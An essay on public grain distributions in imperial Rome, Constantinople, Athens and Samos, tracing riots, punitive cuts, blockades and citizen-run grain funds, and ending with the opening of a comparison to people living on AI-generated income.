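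The crowd of 22 BC wanted food, but it was still using politics. It forced the senate to vote because it wanted Augustus to have more power. Romans also still had votes in elections, and they tried to use them for Augustus. According to the timeline in *Rome without Augustus*, voters kept one of the two consulships of 21 BC for him, he refused it, and there was violence over who should have it instead.

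Later emperors answered complaints about food with money or explanations. When the people protested about the price of grain in AD 19, Tiberius fixed the price for buyers and paid the merchants 2 sesterces a modius to make up the difference. This helped people who were not on the register as well as those who were. In AD 32 the price of grain nearly caused a riot, and for several days the theatre crowd made demands of the emperor more freely than was usual. Tiberius blamed the magistrates and the senate for failing to control the crowd, but he also listed the provinces that sent grain and pointed out that he was importing far more than Augustus had. He evidently thought he owed the people an account of the supply.

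In AD 51 a crowd trapped Claudius in a corner of the Forum while he was hearing cases, and soldiers had to force a way out for him. Tacitus writes in *The Annals* that the city had fifteen days' food left and that only a mild winter saved it. He complains that Rome had come to stake its people's lives on ships and luck. Suetonius, who gives no date, says that people pelted Claudius with abuse and pieces of bread, and that he escaped into the palace by a back door. He says Claudius then did everything he could to bring in grain, even in winter, and he lists the insurance for merchants among these efforts.

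Most grain ships sailed between late May and early September. A merchant who sailed in winter could expect a high price in Rome but might lose his ship and cargo, so Claudius offered to cover the loss. It is uncertain whether the riot prompted this offer. Some historians date it to AD 41, when Claudius came to power and the city reportedly had only eight days' grain. In that case he made the offer ten years before the mob caught him, and fear of a riot was enough to prompt it. Ruter adds that the scheme did not lengthen the sailing season, although later incentives did enlarge the fleet.

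Crowds had much less success when they wanted something other than food. In AD 61 a slave murdered his master, the prefect of the city, and by ancient custom all 400 slaves in the household had to die. A crowd besieged the senate house to save them and later gathered with stones and torches to stop the execution, but Nero lined the road with soldiers and the slaves were killed. The following year Nero divorced his wife Octavia. On a rumour that he had taken her back, people knocked down the statues of her rival Poppaea and carried Octavia's through the streets. Soldiers drove them off with whips and drawn weapons, and Octavia was dead within weeks.

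One difference is that food rioters demanded something the emperor already claimed to do, so he could give way and look generous. Sparing the slaves meant overruling the senate on a point of law, and taking Octavia back meant letting the crowd choose his wife. Another difference is that Nero's soldiers obeyed him. The events of AD 190 show what could happen when an emperor's soldiers were divided.

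Cleander, a former slave, then ran the government for the emperor Commodus and sold public offices, including 25 consulships in one year. Dio, who lived through the reign, says that the prefect of the grain supply, Papirius Dionysius, made a famine worse so that people would blame Cleander. During the chariot races, a group of children led by a tall girl ran into the Circus shouting insults, and the crowd joined in. The people then marched on the suburban villa where Commodus was staying, blessing him and cursing Cleander. Soldiers killed a few of them, but the crowd kept going, encouraged by its numbers and by the strength of the emperor's guard. Commodus panicked and had Cleander killed.

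Herodian, another Greek historian of the period, gives a different account in his history of the empire after Marcus Aurelius. In his version, Cleander himself had bought up most of the grain, planning to win over the people and the army by handing it out during the shortage. Cleander's cavalry rode down the protesters and chased them to the gates of Rome. People threw stones and tiles from the roofs, and the infantry stationed in the city joined them against the cavalry. Commodus knew nothing of this until his sister burst in and told him. He then sent out Cleander's head on a spear.

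Dio and Herodian disagree about who hoarded the grain, and neither could have seen inside the granaries. In both accounts, an official tried to use a shortage for his own ends, and the crowd won because some of the soldiers would not fight it. The crowd gained only a change of officials. Herodian says the people welcomed Commodus back into the city with enthusiasm, and he began killing people without warning on the word of any accuser. Dio says Commodus had Dionysius killed too. Commodus died in 192 in a plot by his guard commander, his chamberlain and his mistress.

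From 22 BC to AD 190, rioters got grain, price controls and the removal of a hated minister, but no food riot restored the people's elections or their power to make laws, or gave them a say in choosing the prefect.

### Why Augustus kept the dole

Augustus considered ending the dole after a severe shortage. Suetonius quotes him as writing, "I was strongly inclined to do away forever with distributions of grain." He thought people relied on the handouts and neglected farming. He kept the dole because he felt sure that someone would one day bring it back to win popularity. Suetonius does not date the remark, but he says that Augustus had just expelled gladiators and slaves for sale from the city, as Dio reports for the famine of AD 6.

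The complaint about farming is hard to assess. Free grain from overseas may have reduced what farmers near Rome could sell, and it may have drawn labourers to the city, although the cap on the number of recipients already limited that migration. Suetonius says that from then on Augustus managed the scheme with as much regard for farmers and grain dealers as for the people.

He kept the dole because he expected that a future politician would restore it and collect the gratitude, so abolishing it would have made him less popular without ending it for good. He had reason to expect this, since the grain sales that Sulla ended had come back within eight years. He does not mention riots, obedience or his own dignity, though he may have thought of all three.

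Competition among the powerful was therefore the recipients' best protection, and that protection weakened when one family had no serious rivals. Caesar's limit on the number of recipients did not survive the struggle for power after his death, but Augustus's lasted two centuries.

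## When the grain was cut off

Once the emperors controlled the grain, they could withhold it. Suetonius writes that Caligula (AD 37 to 41) sometimes shut the granaries and told the people to expect hunger. He gives no date or reason, and the story appears in a long list of Caligula's cruelties, so it may be gossip. The clearer cases come from the eastern half of the empire in the fourth and fifth centuries. Rome more often ran short because a rebel or an invader had taken the provinces that grew its grain or the ports it passed through, which left the ruler in trouble along with the people he fed.

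### Daily bread

By the fourth century the state gave out bread instead of wheat. Virlouvet thinks the change probably came under the emperor Aurelian (270 to 275). People who had collected a sack of grain once a month now came every day, so the state needed distribution points all over the city. These were flights of steps, which first appear by name in a law of 364 about Constantinople.

In 369 the emperor Valentinian I set the daily ration at Rome at 36 Roman ounces of good bread, free. It replaced 50 ounces of coarse bread sold at a low price. The new ration weighed just under a kilogram and took somewhat less wheat than the old grain ration of five modii a month, but recipients didn't have to grind the wheat or pay a baker. They also got oil and, for five months of the year, pork.

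Daily bread made recipients more vulnerable because they felt a cut the next day, whereas a month's supply of wheat could have fed them through a few weeks of a dispute.

Constantinople had its own distribution from 332, two years after Constantine dedicated the city as his new capital. The emperors wanted the city to grow fast, so besides bread for ordinary residents they offered rations to people who built houses there. This bread, the *panis aedium*, went with the house when it was sold. Units of the palace guard also received rations. Part of the free bread therefore subsidized property owners and soldiers, and the distribution was based even less on need than at Rome.

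### Punishing a city

In 342 two rival bishops, Paul and Macedonius, were fighting over the church of Constantinople. The emperor Constantius II told his general Hermogenes, who was on his way to Thrace, to expel Paul. A crowd defending Paul burned the general's house, dragged him through the streets and killed him. Constantius rode some 800 miles from Antioch, expelled Paul and reduced the city's free bread. The church historian Socrates writes that Constantius withdrew more than 40,000 of the nearly 80,000 "measures" of Alexandrian wheat that his father, Constantine, had granted each day (*Paul is again ejected from the Church by Constantius*, on CCEL, an online library of Christian texts).

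These measures were almost certainly not modii. At the old rate of five modii a month, 80,000 a day would have supplied 480,000 recipients, far more people than lived in Constantinople twelve years after its foundation. Historians usually read the figure as 80,000 daily rations. Socrates does not explain whether half the recipients lost their bread or all of them got half as much. Either way, the cut must have affected many people who had taken no part in killing Hermogenes.

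The city may have been on reduced rations for fifteen years, since the philosopher Themistius later took credit for recovering bread for it from Constantius, probably on an embassy in 357. His first surviving speech, also addressed to Constantius, is about a ruler's love of mankind. Historians used to date it to the late 340s or 350, but *Violence at Constantinople in A.D. 341–2 and Themistius, Oration 1* (2015) argues that the riot prompted it and dates it as early as March 342. If so, Themistius was recommending mercy to an emperor who had just punished the city.

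A much smaller cut followed under Theodosius I (379 to 395), when Constantinople lost its bread for half a day because somebody had murdered a Gothic soldier. Edward Gibbon mentions this in a footnote, reproduced as CCEL's *Note 133 From Chapter 26 of the Decline & Fall*, and took the story from Libanius, a teacher of public speaking at Antioch.

The best-documented case is Antioch in 387, because Libanius and the preacher John Chrysostom both lived there and spoke about it at length. *Rewolta podatkowa w Antiochii (387) w świetle przekazów Libaniusza i Jana Chryzostoma* (Szczur 2009, in Polish) reconstructs the events from their speeches. Early that year officials read out a decree raising taxes. A crowd tried to break into the governor's residence, wrecked a public bath and burned painted portraits of the imperial family. Then, although attacking the emperor's image was treason, it pulled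 down the bronze statues of Theodosius, his son and his late wife Flaccilla and dragged them through the streets.

The authorities quickly identified rioters and arsonists from the lower classes and had them beheaded, burned or thrown to wild animals. Theodosius then punished the whole city. He took away its rank as regional capital and put it under neighbouring Laodicea, which had been its rival from the earliest times, according to the church historian Theodoret in a translation on CCEL. He closed the theatres, the baths and the racecourse, and stopped the free bread for the poor.

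Two commissioners, Caesarius and Hellebichus, put the city's councillors on trial but left the sentences to the emperor. Caesarius reached Constantinople in under a week and recommended mercy. Antioch's aged bishop was already there, pleading for the city. Theodosius pardoned Antioch and restored the bread along with everything else he had taken away. The news reached the city around Palm Sunday, so the poor had gone without the bread for about seven weeks at most.

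Szczur considers the penalty fairly mild and warns that both speakers were trying to persuade an audience rather than record facts, and had every reason to praise the emperor's mercy. Still, the penalty does look mild beside the massacre at Thessalonica, where a crowd killed a general named Botheric in 390. Gibbon, in CCEL's *Civil Wars, Reign Of Theodosius*, tells how Theodosius's soldiers invited the townspeople to the games and then slaughtered them for three hours. The lowest count of the dead was 7,000.

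In the early 450s the governor of Alexandria, Florus, likewise stopped the city's grain, baths and shows after a crowd rioting over the choice of bishop burned soldiers alive. The historian Priscus, who was there, says he advised Florus to meet the people in the racecourse and promise to restore everything, and that the trouble then ended.

### Why the cases are few

These crowds had killed an emperor's general or soldiers, or attacked his statues, and none of them was rioting about food. Rulers treated hungry crowds differently, as the early emperors had done at Rome. When people in Constantinople burned down the city prefect's house during a bread shortage in 409, the government reorganised the shipping from Egypt. Cutting the ration of people already rioting for bread would only have made things worse.

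Emperors also did not always cut off the grain when they had an excuse. In 353 the people of Antioch killed their governor, Theophilus, and Constantius, who had halved Constantinople's bread eleven years before, did not punish the city. Libanius reminded Theodosius of this in 387. A quick pardon could appeal to an emperor because it let him appear generous with bread the city had been receiving all along. Szczur describes the privileges that Antioch recovered as marks of the tie between the ruler, the city and its leading men, a tie that a sensible ruler would not want to leave broken.

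Known suspensions are probably rare partly because few records survive. We know about the half-day without bread at Constantinople only because Libanius used it in a speech, and other short suspensions may have gone unrecorded.

Officials had registers and could have struck off rioters by name, but none of these accounts describes their doing so. Courts dealt with individuals, while the emperor dealt with whole cities, perhaps partly because it was hard to identify the rioters in a crowd. Punishing a whole city also put pressure on people who had not rioted to restrain those who might. At Antioch, most people believed that Theodosius blamed the councillors, who had not pulled down any statues but were supposed to keep order. Good behaviour therefore gave a recipient little protection. He could lose his bread because of what his neighbours did, and he got it back when a bishop or a philosopher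 won over the emperor.

### Who could stop the ships

A ruler could give or withhold only the grain that reached him. He depended on provinces to grow it, on shippers to carry it, and on soldiers to hold the provinces and the sea routes. Anyone who cut off the supply before it reached him put pressure on both the ruler and the people who depended on him for food.

Sextus Pompey cut off Rome's grain before there were emperors. He was the younger son of the Pompey who had once managed the city's grain. After Caesar's murder he took Sicily and later Sardinia, and his fleet stopped grain ships bound for Italy. In 40 BC, according to Appian, Antony and Octavian (the future Augustus), who controlled Rome, announced new taxes to pay for a war against Sextus. A starving crowd stoned Octavian in the Forum until Antony's soldiers rescued him and threw the bodies of the dead into the Tiber. Cassius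 Dio says that people at the games cheered the statue of Neptune because Sextus called himself the god's son.

Hunger in Rome pushed Antony and Octavian to make peace with Sextus near Naples in 39 BC. They let him keep the islands in return for grain and open seas. The war soon started again, and in 36 BC Octavian's admiral Agrippa destroyed Sextus's fleet. But for three years Sextus had been able to decide whether people in Rome had food, though he held no office in the city, and the crowd had been his most effective ally there.

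After that, Augustus barred senators from entering Egypt without his permission. Tacitus explains that Augustus feared someone might hold the province with a small force and starve Italy. The fear was reasonable, as later revolts showed. In AD 68 Clodius Macer, the commander in Africa, rebelled and held back grain ships. The next year the general Vespasian claimed the throne, and the governor of Egypt was the first to have his troops swear loyalty to him. Vespasian went to Alexandria while his allies marched on Italy. He planned to keep Egypt's grain from his rival Vitellius and to seize Africa as well, so that hunger would divide Rome.

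Vespasian never had to carry out his plan to withhold Egypt's grain, because his supporters took Rome in December 69. Tacitus writes that the city then had only ten days' grain left, and that Vespasian sent grain on his fastest ships though the sea was still dangerous. People in Rome had no part in choosing between Vespasian and his rival Vitellius, but their food that winter depended on whichever of them held Egypt.

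From the 330s Egypt's grain went to Constantine's new capital, Constantinople, and Rome lived mainly on grain from Africa, so each city relied on one main source. In 335 the enemies of Athanasius, the bishop of Alexandria, accused him of threatening to stop the grain ships. Athanasius denied it, but Constantine thought a bishop in the port might be able to stop them, and banished him to Trier in Gaul.

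In 397 Gildo, a Moorish prince who commanded the Roman army in Africa, held back Rome's grain. Separate emperors ruled the East and the West by then, and Gildo transferred his loyalty to the eastern one. Stilicho, the general who governed the West for the thirteen-year-old emperor Honorius, brought in supplies from Gaul and Spain, then sent Gildo's brother Mascezel to Africa with about 5,000 men. Gildo lost and was dead by the summer of 398. In a poem by Claudian, Stilicho's court poet, the goddess Roma complains that she had lost Egypt to Constantinople, the new capital, and now went hungry at a Moor's pleasure.

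Rome got through that winter because Stilicho could buy grain elsewhere. Ten years later he was dead, invaders had crossed the Rhine, and a rival emperor held much of Gaul.

### Alaric's sieges, 408 to 410

Alaric led an army of Goths who had served the empire and wanted pay, land and a command for him. Honorius lived in Ravenna, behind marshes, where Alaric could not easily reach him, so Alaric marched on Rome in the autumn of 408. His troops lined the banks of the Tiber and stopped everything coming up from the harbour at Portus, according to the church historian Sozomen in tak.la's *Alaric the Goth*.

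Zosimus's *New History* (5.39), a pagan account from about a century later, reports that the city cut the amount of food it prepared each day to half and then to a third of the usual amount. If this applied to the public bread at the rate set in 369, recipients were down to about 330 grams, or 800 kilocalories, a day. Disease followed, and people had to leave the dead inside the walls because the Goths held every road out. Laeta, the widow of the emperor Gratian, and her mother fed large numbers of people for a while out of the allowance that the treasury paid them.

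Zosimus writes that people in Rome were close to eating one another before the city sent envoys to Alaric (*New History 5.40*). Alaric demanded gold, silver, silk and 3,000 pounds of pepper. Once he was paid, he opened certain gates for three days, and the citizens sold or bartered what they had left for food and fetched grain from the port (*New History 5.42*). Almost all the slaves in Rome, 40,000 by Zosimus's count, then left and joined the Goths. The number may be too high, but it is easy to see why they left, since slaves had no public ration and starving owners had little reason to share food with them.

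Honorius still refused terms, and in 409 Alaric returned to Rome. According to Zosimus (*New History* VI,6), he captured the harbour, where the city kept its stores, and threatened to hand them out to his own army. Within days the senate gave him everything he asked for, including a new emperor, the city prefect Attalus. Months of siege had not achieved this.

But Alaric held only the grain already in store, and the next harvest would come from Africa. The commander there, Heraclian, stayed loyal to Honorius and closed the ports. Hunger returned, and Zosimus says that the crowd in the Circus shouted for officials to set a price on human flesh. Alaric wanted to send Goths to take Africa, but Attalus refused, and in 410 Alaric deposed him. That August the Goths plundered Rome for three days.

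This time Rome's own emperor was starving the city. Honorius and Heraclian cut off the grain to defeat Attalus, a usurper in Rome, though the recipients had chosen neither Attalus nor Honorius. In 413 Heraclian himself rebelled and stopped the grain again, then sailed to Italy and lost.

### Carthage and the shrinking of Rome

The Vandals, another people who had crossed the Rhine in 406, reached Africa through Spain. In October 439 their king Geiseric seized Carthage. Gildo and Heraclian had held Africa for a season, but the Vandals kept it for 94 years. A treaty in 442 left Geiseric the richest grain land, and the western government got back only the poorer provinces.

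The government in Italy lost the revenue that paid its soldiers at the same time as it lost Rome's tax grain. Within a few years Valentinian III admitted in a law that his revenues could not feed or clothe even the existing army. For this reason Peter Heather, in *The Fall of the Roman Empire* (2005), considers the loss of Africa's taxes the decisive blow to the western state. The emperor Avitus was short of both food and money in 456. There was famine in Rome while the Vandals controlled the sea, and the people demanded that he send away the Gothic soldiers he had brought, who were eating the city's food. He had to strip bronze from public buildings to pay them off, and without them he soon lost his throne.

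It is harder to tell how much the loss of grain contributed to Rome's shrinking population. Modern estimates put the city at half a million people or more around AD 400, below 100,000 by the 530s and perhaps 30,000 after the wars of the mid-sixth century. These are all inferences, and the best figures behind them come from the free pork distributions. A law of 419 implies about 120,000 recipients, and one of 452 implies a little over 140,000.

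Thirteen years after Carthage fell, the register was longer than it had been before. Registers can be out of date, and the pigs came from southern Italy, which the Vandals did not hold. But a city that had lost most of its people could not have filled such a list. Sicily still sent grain despite Vandal raids, and African pottery kept arriving in Rome, so merchants were still crossing from Carthage. Procopius, a sixth-century historian, says that Geiseric at first agreed to pay a yearly tribute. Some African grain probably still reached the city, but now somebody had to pay for it.

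The steep fall came afterwards. According to an anonymous chronicle, Theoderic, the Gothic king who ruled Italy from 493 to 526, gave the Roman people 120,000 modii of grain a year. That was one percent of the 12 million the dole had once taken, or enough for 2,000 men at the old rate. This figure doesn't show whether people had left because the grain stopped, or the grain was reduced because there were fewer people to feed.

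Chris Wickham, in *Framing the Early Middle Ages* (2005), gives great weight to the break of 439. He argues that Rome had been so large because taxation moved food there regardless of cost, and that once this stopped, the city gradually shrank to the size its own region could support. The timing fits reasonably well, since such a decline takes decades. But there were other causes. The Vandals sacked Rome in 455, and a rebel general sacked it again in 472. Senators who had lost their African estates had less money to spend on servants, builders and shops. From 537, the war between the eastern emperor Justinian and the Goths brought repeated sieges, and the Goths cut the aqueducts during the first. Plague reached Italy in the 540s. Procopius claims that only 500 of the common people were left in Rome when the Goths took it in 546.

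Rome recovered after the sack of 410. Within four years the city prefect was asking for a larger food allowance because so many people were coming back, and African grain was available again by then. After 439 no emperor could promise it, and losing this tax grain probably explains why Rome did not recover a second time.

### The end of free bread at Constantinople

Constantinople kept Egypt two centuries longer. Under Justinian (527 to 565), Egypt shipped about 8 million units of grain a year to the capital. Historians assume the units were artabas, which would make the total about 40 million modii, more than three times what the dole at Rome had used. Only part of the grain became free bread, and the state sold much of the rest.

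Persian armies overran Syria and Palestine in the 610s and then invaded Egypt. In 618, according to a chronicle written in Constantinople around 630, the government of the emperor Heraclius asked people who had been getting free bread to pay three small coins for each loaf. They all paid, but that August the government stopped the distribution altogether.

Heraclius stopped the free bread out of necessity, not as a punishment. He had lost Egypt, which supplied the wheat, and was close to losing the war. A later Byzantine historian says that he meant to move his court to Carthage until the people of Constantinople and their patriarch, the city's bishop, made him swear to stay. Keeping him there did not bring back the Egyptian grain. He recovered Egypt around 629, but Arab armies took it for good in the early 640s, and free bread on the old scale never returned.

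Some public bread survived the cut of 618, and the palace guards were still receiving theirs in 626. In May of that year an official named John tried to cancel the guards' ration and raise the price of a loaf from three coins to eight. Guardsmen and a crowd of other residents shouted against him in Hagia Sophia, and the government dismissed him. Persian troops were on their way to the Bosporus, and the emperor needed the guards to defend the walls.

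## Athens and Samos: distributions run by the citizens themselves

Under the emperors, the people who ate the public grain could appeal to the man who controlled it or riot against him, but they could not vote him out. In some Greek cities, the citizens who received the grain also sat in the assembly that elected the men who handled it, and they could punish those men for misusing it. The best evidence comes from two laws carved on stone, one from Athens in 374/3 BC (the Athenian year ran from summer to summer) and one from the island of Samos a century or more later.

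### The Athenian grain-tax law

Athens had depended on foreign grain for generations. *Philochoros, gifts of grain and the scrutiny of citizens in classical Athens* (Blok 2025) reports one estimate that the city had to import the equivalent of about 780,000 medimnoi of wheat in an average year. An Athenian medimnos was about 52 litres, or six Roman modii. In 376 BC a Spartan fleet kept grain ships from reaching Piraeus, the city's port, until the Athenians defeated it off Naxos.

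Agyrrhios proposed the law during the short peace that followed. He was an old politician who had once led a group of contractors collecting the harbour tax and had later spent years in prison until he repaid a debt to the state. Excavators found the stone in 1986 in the wall of a drain in the Agora, the city's main square. Stroud published the text in *The Athenian Grain-Tax Law of 374/3 B.C.* (1998).

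The law opens with its purpose, which Attic Inscriptions Online's *Law on grain tax from Lemnos, Imbros and Skyros, 374/3 BC* translates as "so that the People may have grain available in common". The state was to auction the right to collect a twelfth of the grain of three north Aegean islands where Athenian citizens had settled, and a separate tax of a fiftieth. Bidders promised to deliver fixed amounts of grain instead of money. One portion was 500 medimnoi, 100 of wheat and 400 of barley. Six men could also form a partnership for 3,000 medimnoi, about one shipload, and the city could recover the whole amount from any one of them.

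Contractors had to name two guarantors for each portion and get them approved by the Council, the 500 citizens who prepared the Assembly's business. They paid 20 drachmas a portion in fees but no deposit, although tax collectors normally paid a fifth of the price in advance. They shipped the grain to Piraeus at their own risk and carted it up to the city at their own expense. There they stored it rent-free in the Aiakeion, a shrine that the city promised to fit with a roof and a door. Within thirty days they had to weigh it out, dry and free of darnel, a poisonous weed. The law fixed a weight for each measure of wheat and barley, so a contractor could not fill the measure with light, poor grain.

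Contractors accepted these risks because they could keep whatever they collected above the promised amount. Engels (2000), in *Das athenische Getreidesteuer-Gesetz des Agyrrhios*, explains that they estimated the harvest and then bid less than a twelfth of it. Stroud puts the state's share at about ten shiploads a year, or 30,000 medimnoi. In the later harvest of 329/8 BC, the three islands grew about 303,000 medimnoi of barley and 111,000 of wheat, and a twelfth of that was about 34,500. Contractors who had promised 30,000 would have kept about 4,500, more than two thirds of it wheat, the more expensive grain. Nobody knows whether that harvest was typical, but the terms look profitable enough to attract bidders.

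### A price set by vote

Every year the Assembly, which was open to all adult male citizens, elected ten men to supervise the weighing and sell the grain in the Agora, at the same meeting where it elected the generals. Electing them was unusual, because Athens filled most of its offices by lot, including most of the fifty or so that dealt with the grain market. Rhodes (1999) notes in *The Athenian Tax Law of 374/3 B.C.*, a review of Stroud's edition, that the Athenians drew lots even for some boards that needed comparable skills, so they evidently wanted to choose these ten men themselves.

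The grain had to arrive before the month of Maimakterion, around November, and nobody could propose selling it before Anthesterion, around February. By February few ships were sailing, the last harvest was running low and prices were usually at their highest. The citizens set these limits by law, which outranked an ordinary vote of the Assembly, so that they could not sell the reserve in a cheap autumn and would have grain when they most needed it.

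The Assembly also set the price of the wheat and barley. After the sale, the ten men presented their accounts to the Assembly and brought the money, which went into the military fund.

Voters therefore had to choose between cheap grain and money for war. Stroud estimates that the sales raised 18 talents a year, enough to keep 18 warships at sea for a month. That is 3.6 drachmas a medimnos, and each drachma off the price would have cost the fund 5 talents a year. Engels suggests that the Assembly usually sold the grain slightly below the market price, but might have charged the full price in wartime to avoid a tax on property. Such a tax fell on richer citizens, but the poorer citizens, who gained most from cheap grain, had more votes.

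The amounts were small. Thirty thousand medimnoi was about 4 percent of the imports Athens needed, or enough to feed 6,000 men for a year. At the rate of the Roman dole, it would have supplied 3,000 recipients. The Athenian law had no rule about who could buy or how much, though a separate order of sale may have existed. The law's main effect was probably to give the city a reserve it could use to hold down prices for a few weeks in late winter. No other source mentions the law, so historians cannot tell how long it lasted.

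Historians also disagree about who paid. Stroud reads the twelfth as a tax on the harvest that fell mainly on the Athenian settlers. They were citizens too, but they had to cross the sea to vote. If a contractor took too much, they could sue him in Athens, but most jurors lived in or around the city and benefited from the grain. Engels doubts that contractors often cheated the settlers, though he thinks non-citizens farming on the islands were easier to cheat.

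Harris (1999), in *Notes on the New Grain-Tax Law*, agrees that the law changed the method of payment from cash to grain, but he takes the twelfth to be a toll on grain passing through the islands' harbours. He thinks a democracy would not have taxed its citizens' crops as the tyrant Peisistratus had. Engels replies that a toll would have made grain on its way to Athens more expensive, defeating the law's purpose. Stroud's reading fits the law's stated aim better. If it is right, the Athenian majority fed itself partly at the expense of a minority of citizens whom it could outvote.

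### The Samian grain fund

Athens sold its public grain, while Samos gave it away. CHANGE's *Grain law followed by a list of contributors towards a grain-fund*, an entry in a database of ancient inscriptions about money, dates the Samian law to about 250 BC, while Engels dates it to about 200 BC. The Samian scheme resembled a modern public wealth fund in that the city kept the capital and spent only the income.

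Citizens gave the capital. The surviving entries in the list of donors are for gifts of between 50 and 1,000 drachmas, which add up to 16,800. Engels estimates that the full list had about 300 donors, who gave not much more than 50,000 drachmas in total.

Each division of the citizen body elected men to lend out the money at interest, and borrowers had to pledge property as security. The lenders passed the interest to two other sets of officials. Men in charge of the grain supply, who had to own property worth at least 3 talents, bought grain from Anaia, a mainland district that Samos controlled. Farmers there paid a twentieth of their crop to the goddess Hera, whose grain was priced at 5 drachmas and 2 obols, probably per medimnos. The assembly also appointed a separate grain-buyer, who had to own property worth at least 2 talents and could buy at Anaia or wherever he found a good price.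 Officials could lend out any leftover interest, which would have made the fund grow.

The city then gave every resident citizen the same free share of two measures a month, division by division, until the grain ran out. Rich citizens qualified as well as poor ones, as at Rome.

An official who kept the money instead of lending it, or who lent it and kept the interest, owed a penalty of 10,000 drachmas. That was more than half the minimum property required of a man in charge of the grain supply and five sixths of the minimum for the grain-buyer (a talent was 6,000 drachmas). The property requirements gave the city something to seize, but they also kept poor citizens, who could help elect the managers, out of these posts.

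The same fine of 10,000 drachmas applied to anyone who used the fund for another purpose, such as a war or a festival, or even proposed doing so. Athens had restricted the date of its sale, but Samos restricted what citizens could propose doing with the money. A later assembly could presumably have repealed the law, so this clause protected the fund only as long as citizens wanted to keep it.

Another rule gave each division a reason to elect its lender carefully. If he failed to hand over the interest, his division could pay it for him to receive its grain. Otherwise, it seems, its members went without. The law also fined citizens who stayed away from the assembly, probably the one at which the officials were chosen.

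Despite all this care, the fund bought little grain. At 10 percent, a common rate for such loans, 50,000 drachmas earned 5,000 a year, which bought about 940 medimnoi at the price of Hera's grain. A man ate about 5 medimnoi of wheat a year, so the fund could have fully fed fewer than 190 men, which is fewer than the number of people who had paid into it. The same 940 medimnoi would have supplied 94 recipients of the dole at Rome for a year.

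The size of the Samian measure is uncertain. Engels thinks it was about a day's ration and that the distributions lasted about four months. In that case each citizen got about eight days' food a year, worth less than a drachma. Poor Samians still had to buy nearly all their bread. Engels sees the distribution mainly as a way to strengthen harmony among the citizens.

Engels reports that Daniel Gargola instead thinks the law was mainly meant to turn the temple's grain income into cash, since the fund bought grain already in Samian territory. But the law also allowed the fund to buy grain elsewhere, and the donors are unlikely to have contributed up to 1,000 drachmas each just to simplify a temple's accounts. Still, the temple did gain a regular customer, and the scheme may have had both purposes.

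Most Greek cities with a grain fund sold the grain instead of giving it away as Samos did. Paul Veyne called free grain one of the best-known institutions of Greek cities in this period, but Engels points out that Veyne cites only Samos and Rhodes, where by old custom the rich supplied the poor. Coronea, in central Greece, used a gift of about 1,000 drachmas to buy enough grain to sell each citizen eight or nine days' rations. Tauromenium in Sicily had more than 140 talents, about seventeen times the capital of the Samian fund, but for several years it seems to have bought no grain and simply invested the money. Sicily had plenty of grain, so the citizens may not have needed it, but the fund had still become an ordinary investment, which the Samian clause against other uses was designed to prevent.

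### The gift from Egypt and the citizen roll

Citizens who ran their own distributions could still be strict about who counted as a citizen. In 451 BC the Athenians passed a law, proposed by Pericles, that limited citizenship to people with two Athenian parents. Six years later, according to the usual account, an Egyptian ruler named Psammetichos sent the city 30,000 medimnoi of grain. Before sharing it out, the Athenians checked the claimants and found that 4,760 of them were not entitled to be citizens. The other 14,240 received the grain. Plutarch puts the gift at 40,000 medimnoi and adds that the Athenians sold the people they had disqualified into slavery.

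Citizens had a clear motive to remove others from the list, because the amount of grain was fixed. Shared among all 19,000 claimants, the gift came to about 1.6 medimnoi each. Removing the 4,760 raised each remaining share by a third, to 2.1 medimnoi, or roughly five months' wheat for one man.

But the story may combine separate events. Blok argues that the ancient account mixes the purge up with the scrutiny of 346/5 BC, a century later, when the citizens of every district voted on one another's status. The Council checked people who received public benefits, but these groups numbered in the tens or hundreds, and it could hardly have examined thousands of men waiting for grain. Pericles's law also applied only to people born after it passed, so it gave no reason to remove adults in 445. The round total of 19,000 is another reason for caution.

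In *Egyptian grain to Athens*, Luraghi (2025) accepts that the gift and the purge come from separate passages of Philochorus, an Athenian historian, but still finds the gift plausible in 445/4 BC. Athens had recently helped Egyptian rebels against Persia, and Psammetichos may have been a local ruler in the western Nile delta who was related to one of the rebel leaders. The Athenians named each year after an official, and Philochorus dated the gift to the year of Lysimachides. A second Lysimachides held the same post in 339/8 BC, but Luraghi thinks a gift then is unlikely because Egypt had just fallen to Persia again.

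If Blok is right, greed for grain did not cause the purge. Better evidence that the Athenians were strict about eligibility comes from about 410 BC, when they voted an obol (a sixth of a drachma) a day to the children of men whom a short-lived oligarchy had murdered. They excluded illegitimate and adopted children, even though they had relaxed Pericles's law during the war. Athens did help one group according to need, paying a small daily allowance to disabled citizens with less than 300 drachmas' worth of property. Slaves and resident foreigners, who did much of the work of importing the city's food, had no claim to these payments.

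### Rich Athenians and the grain trade

The Assembly's control over public grain mattered less if ordinary citizens relied on a few rich men for the rest. Moreno (2007) argues in *Feeding the Democracy* that Athens depended on grain from as far away as modern Ukraine and southern Russia, and that wealthy Athenians dominated the supply. In the fifth century BC they profited from land that Athens had seized abroad, above all on the nearby island of Euboea. In the fourth, leading politicians had personal ties to the kings of the Bosporus, a realm around the Crimea, and some prominent Athenians traded in its wheat.

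One reply is that the Bosporan kings mattered less than Moreno's argument requires. The orator Demosthenes said they sent 400,000 medimnoi a year, as much as all other foreign suppliers together. He was arguing for keeping a king's privileges at Athens, so he had a reason to exaggerate. The archaeologist Gocha Tsetskhladze, whose work Blok discusses, thinks the kings supplied Athens only occasionally and were not its main source. Most grain dealers in the city were resident foreigners, who mainly sold barley. Athenians had a lucrative share of the wheat trade, but barley was the more common food.

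A second reply is that the Assembly could regulate traders, whoever they were. The grain supply was on its agenda at least ten times a year. Athenians and resident foreigners could not ship grain to any other port, and importers had to send two thirds of what they landed at Piraeus up to the city. The law capped dealers' profits and limited how much each could buy up, and some offences carried the death penalty. Rich men might control the contacts abroad, but they had to sell at home under rules that poorer citizens had voted for. The Assembly had the most power over grain once it had landed, so Moreno's argument is strongest on how Athens got its grain.

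Neither the rich nor the Assembly controlled the sea route that brought grain to Athens. In 340 BC Philip II of Macedon seized merchant ships carrying grain to the city, 230 by one ancient count and 180 by another. Athens went to war, and Philip defeated it in 338. The Macedonians ended the democracy in 322. When it returned in 307, Antigonus, one of the generals fighting over Alexander's empire, gave the city 150,000 medimnoi of grain, about five times what the island tax had brought in each year.

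## Whether people living on AI-generated income would stand where the Romans stood

Citizens of Athens and Samos voted on the grain they received, while the men on the grain register in imperial Rome could only petition the emperor or riot. Several writers on artificial intelligence fear that people living on income from AI would at first have as much power as the Athenians but gradually become as weak as the Romans.

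### Why governments need their people

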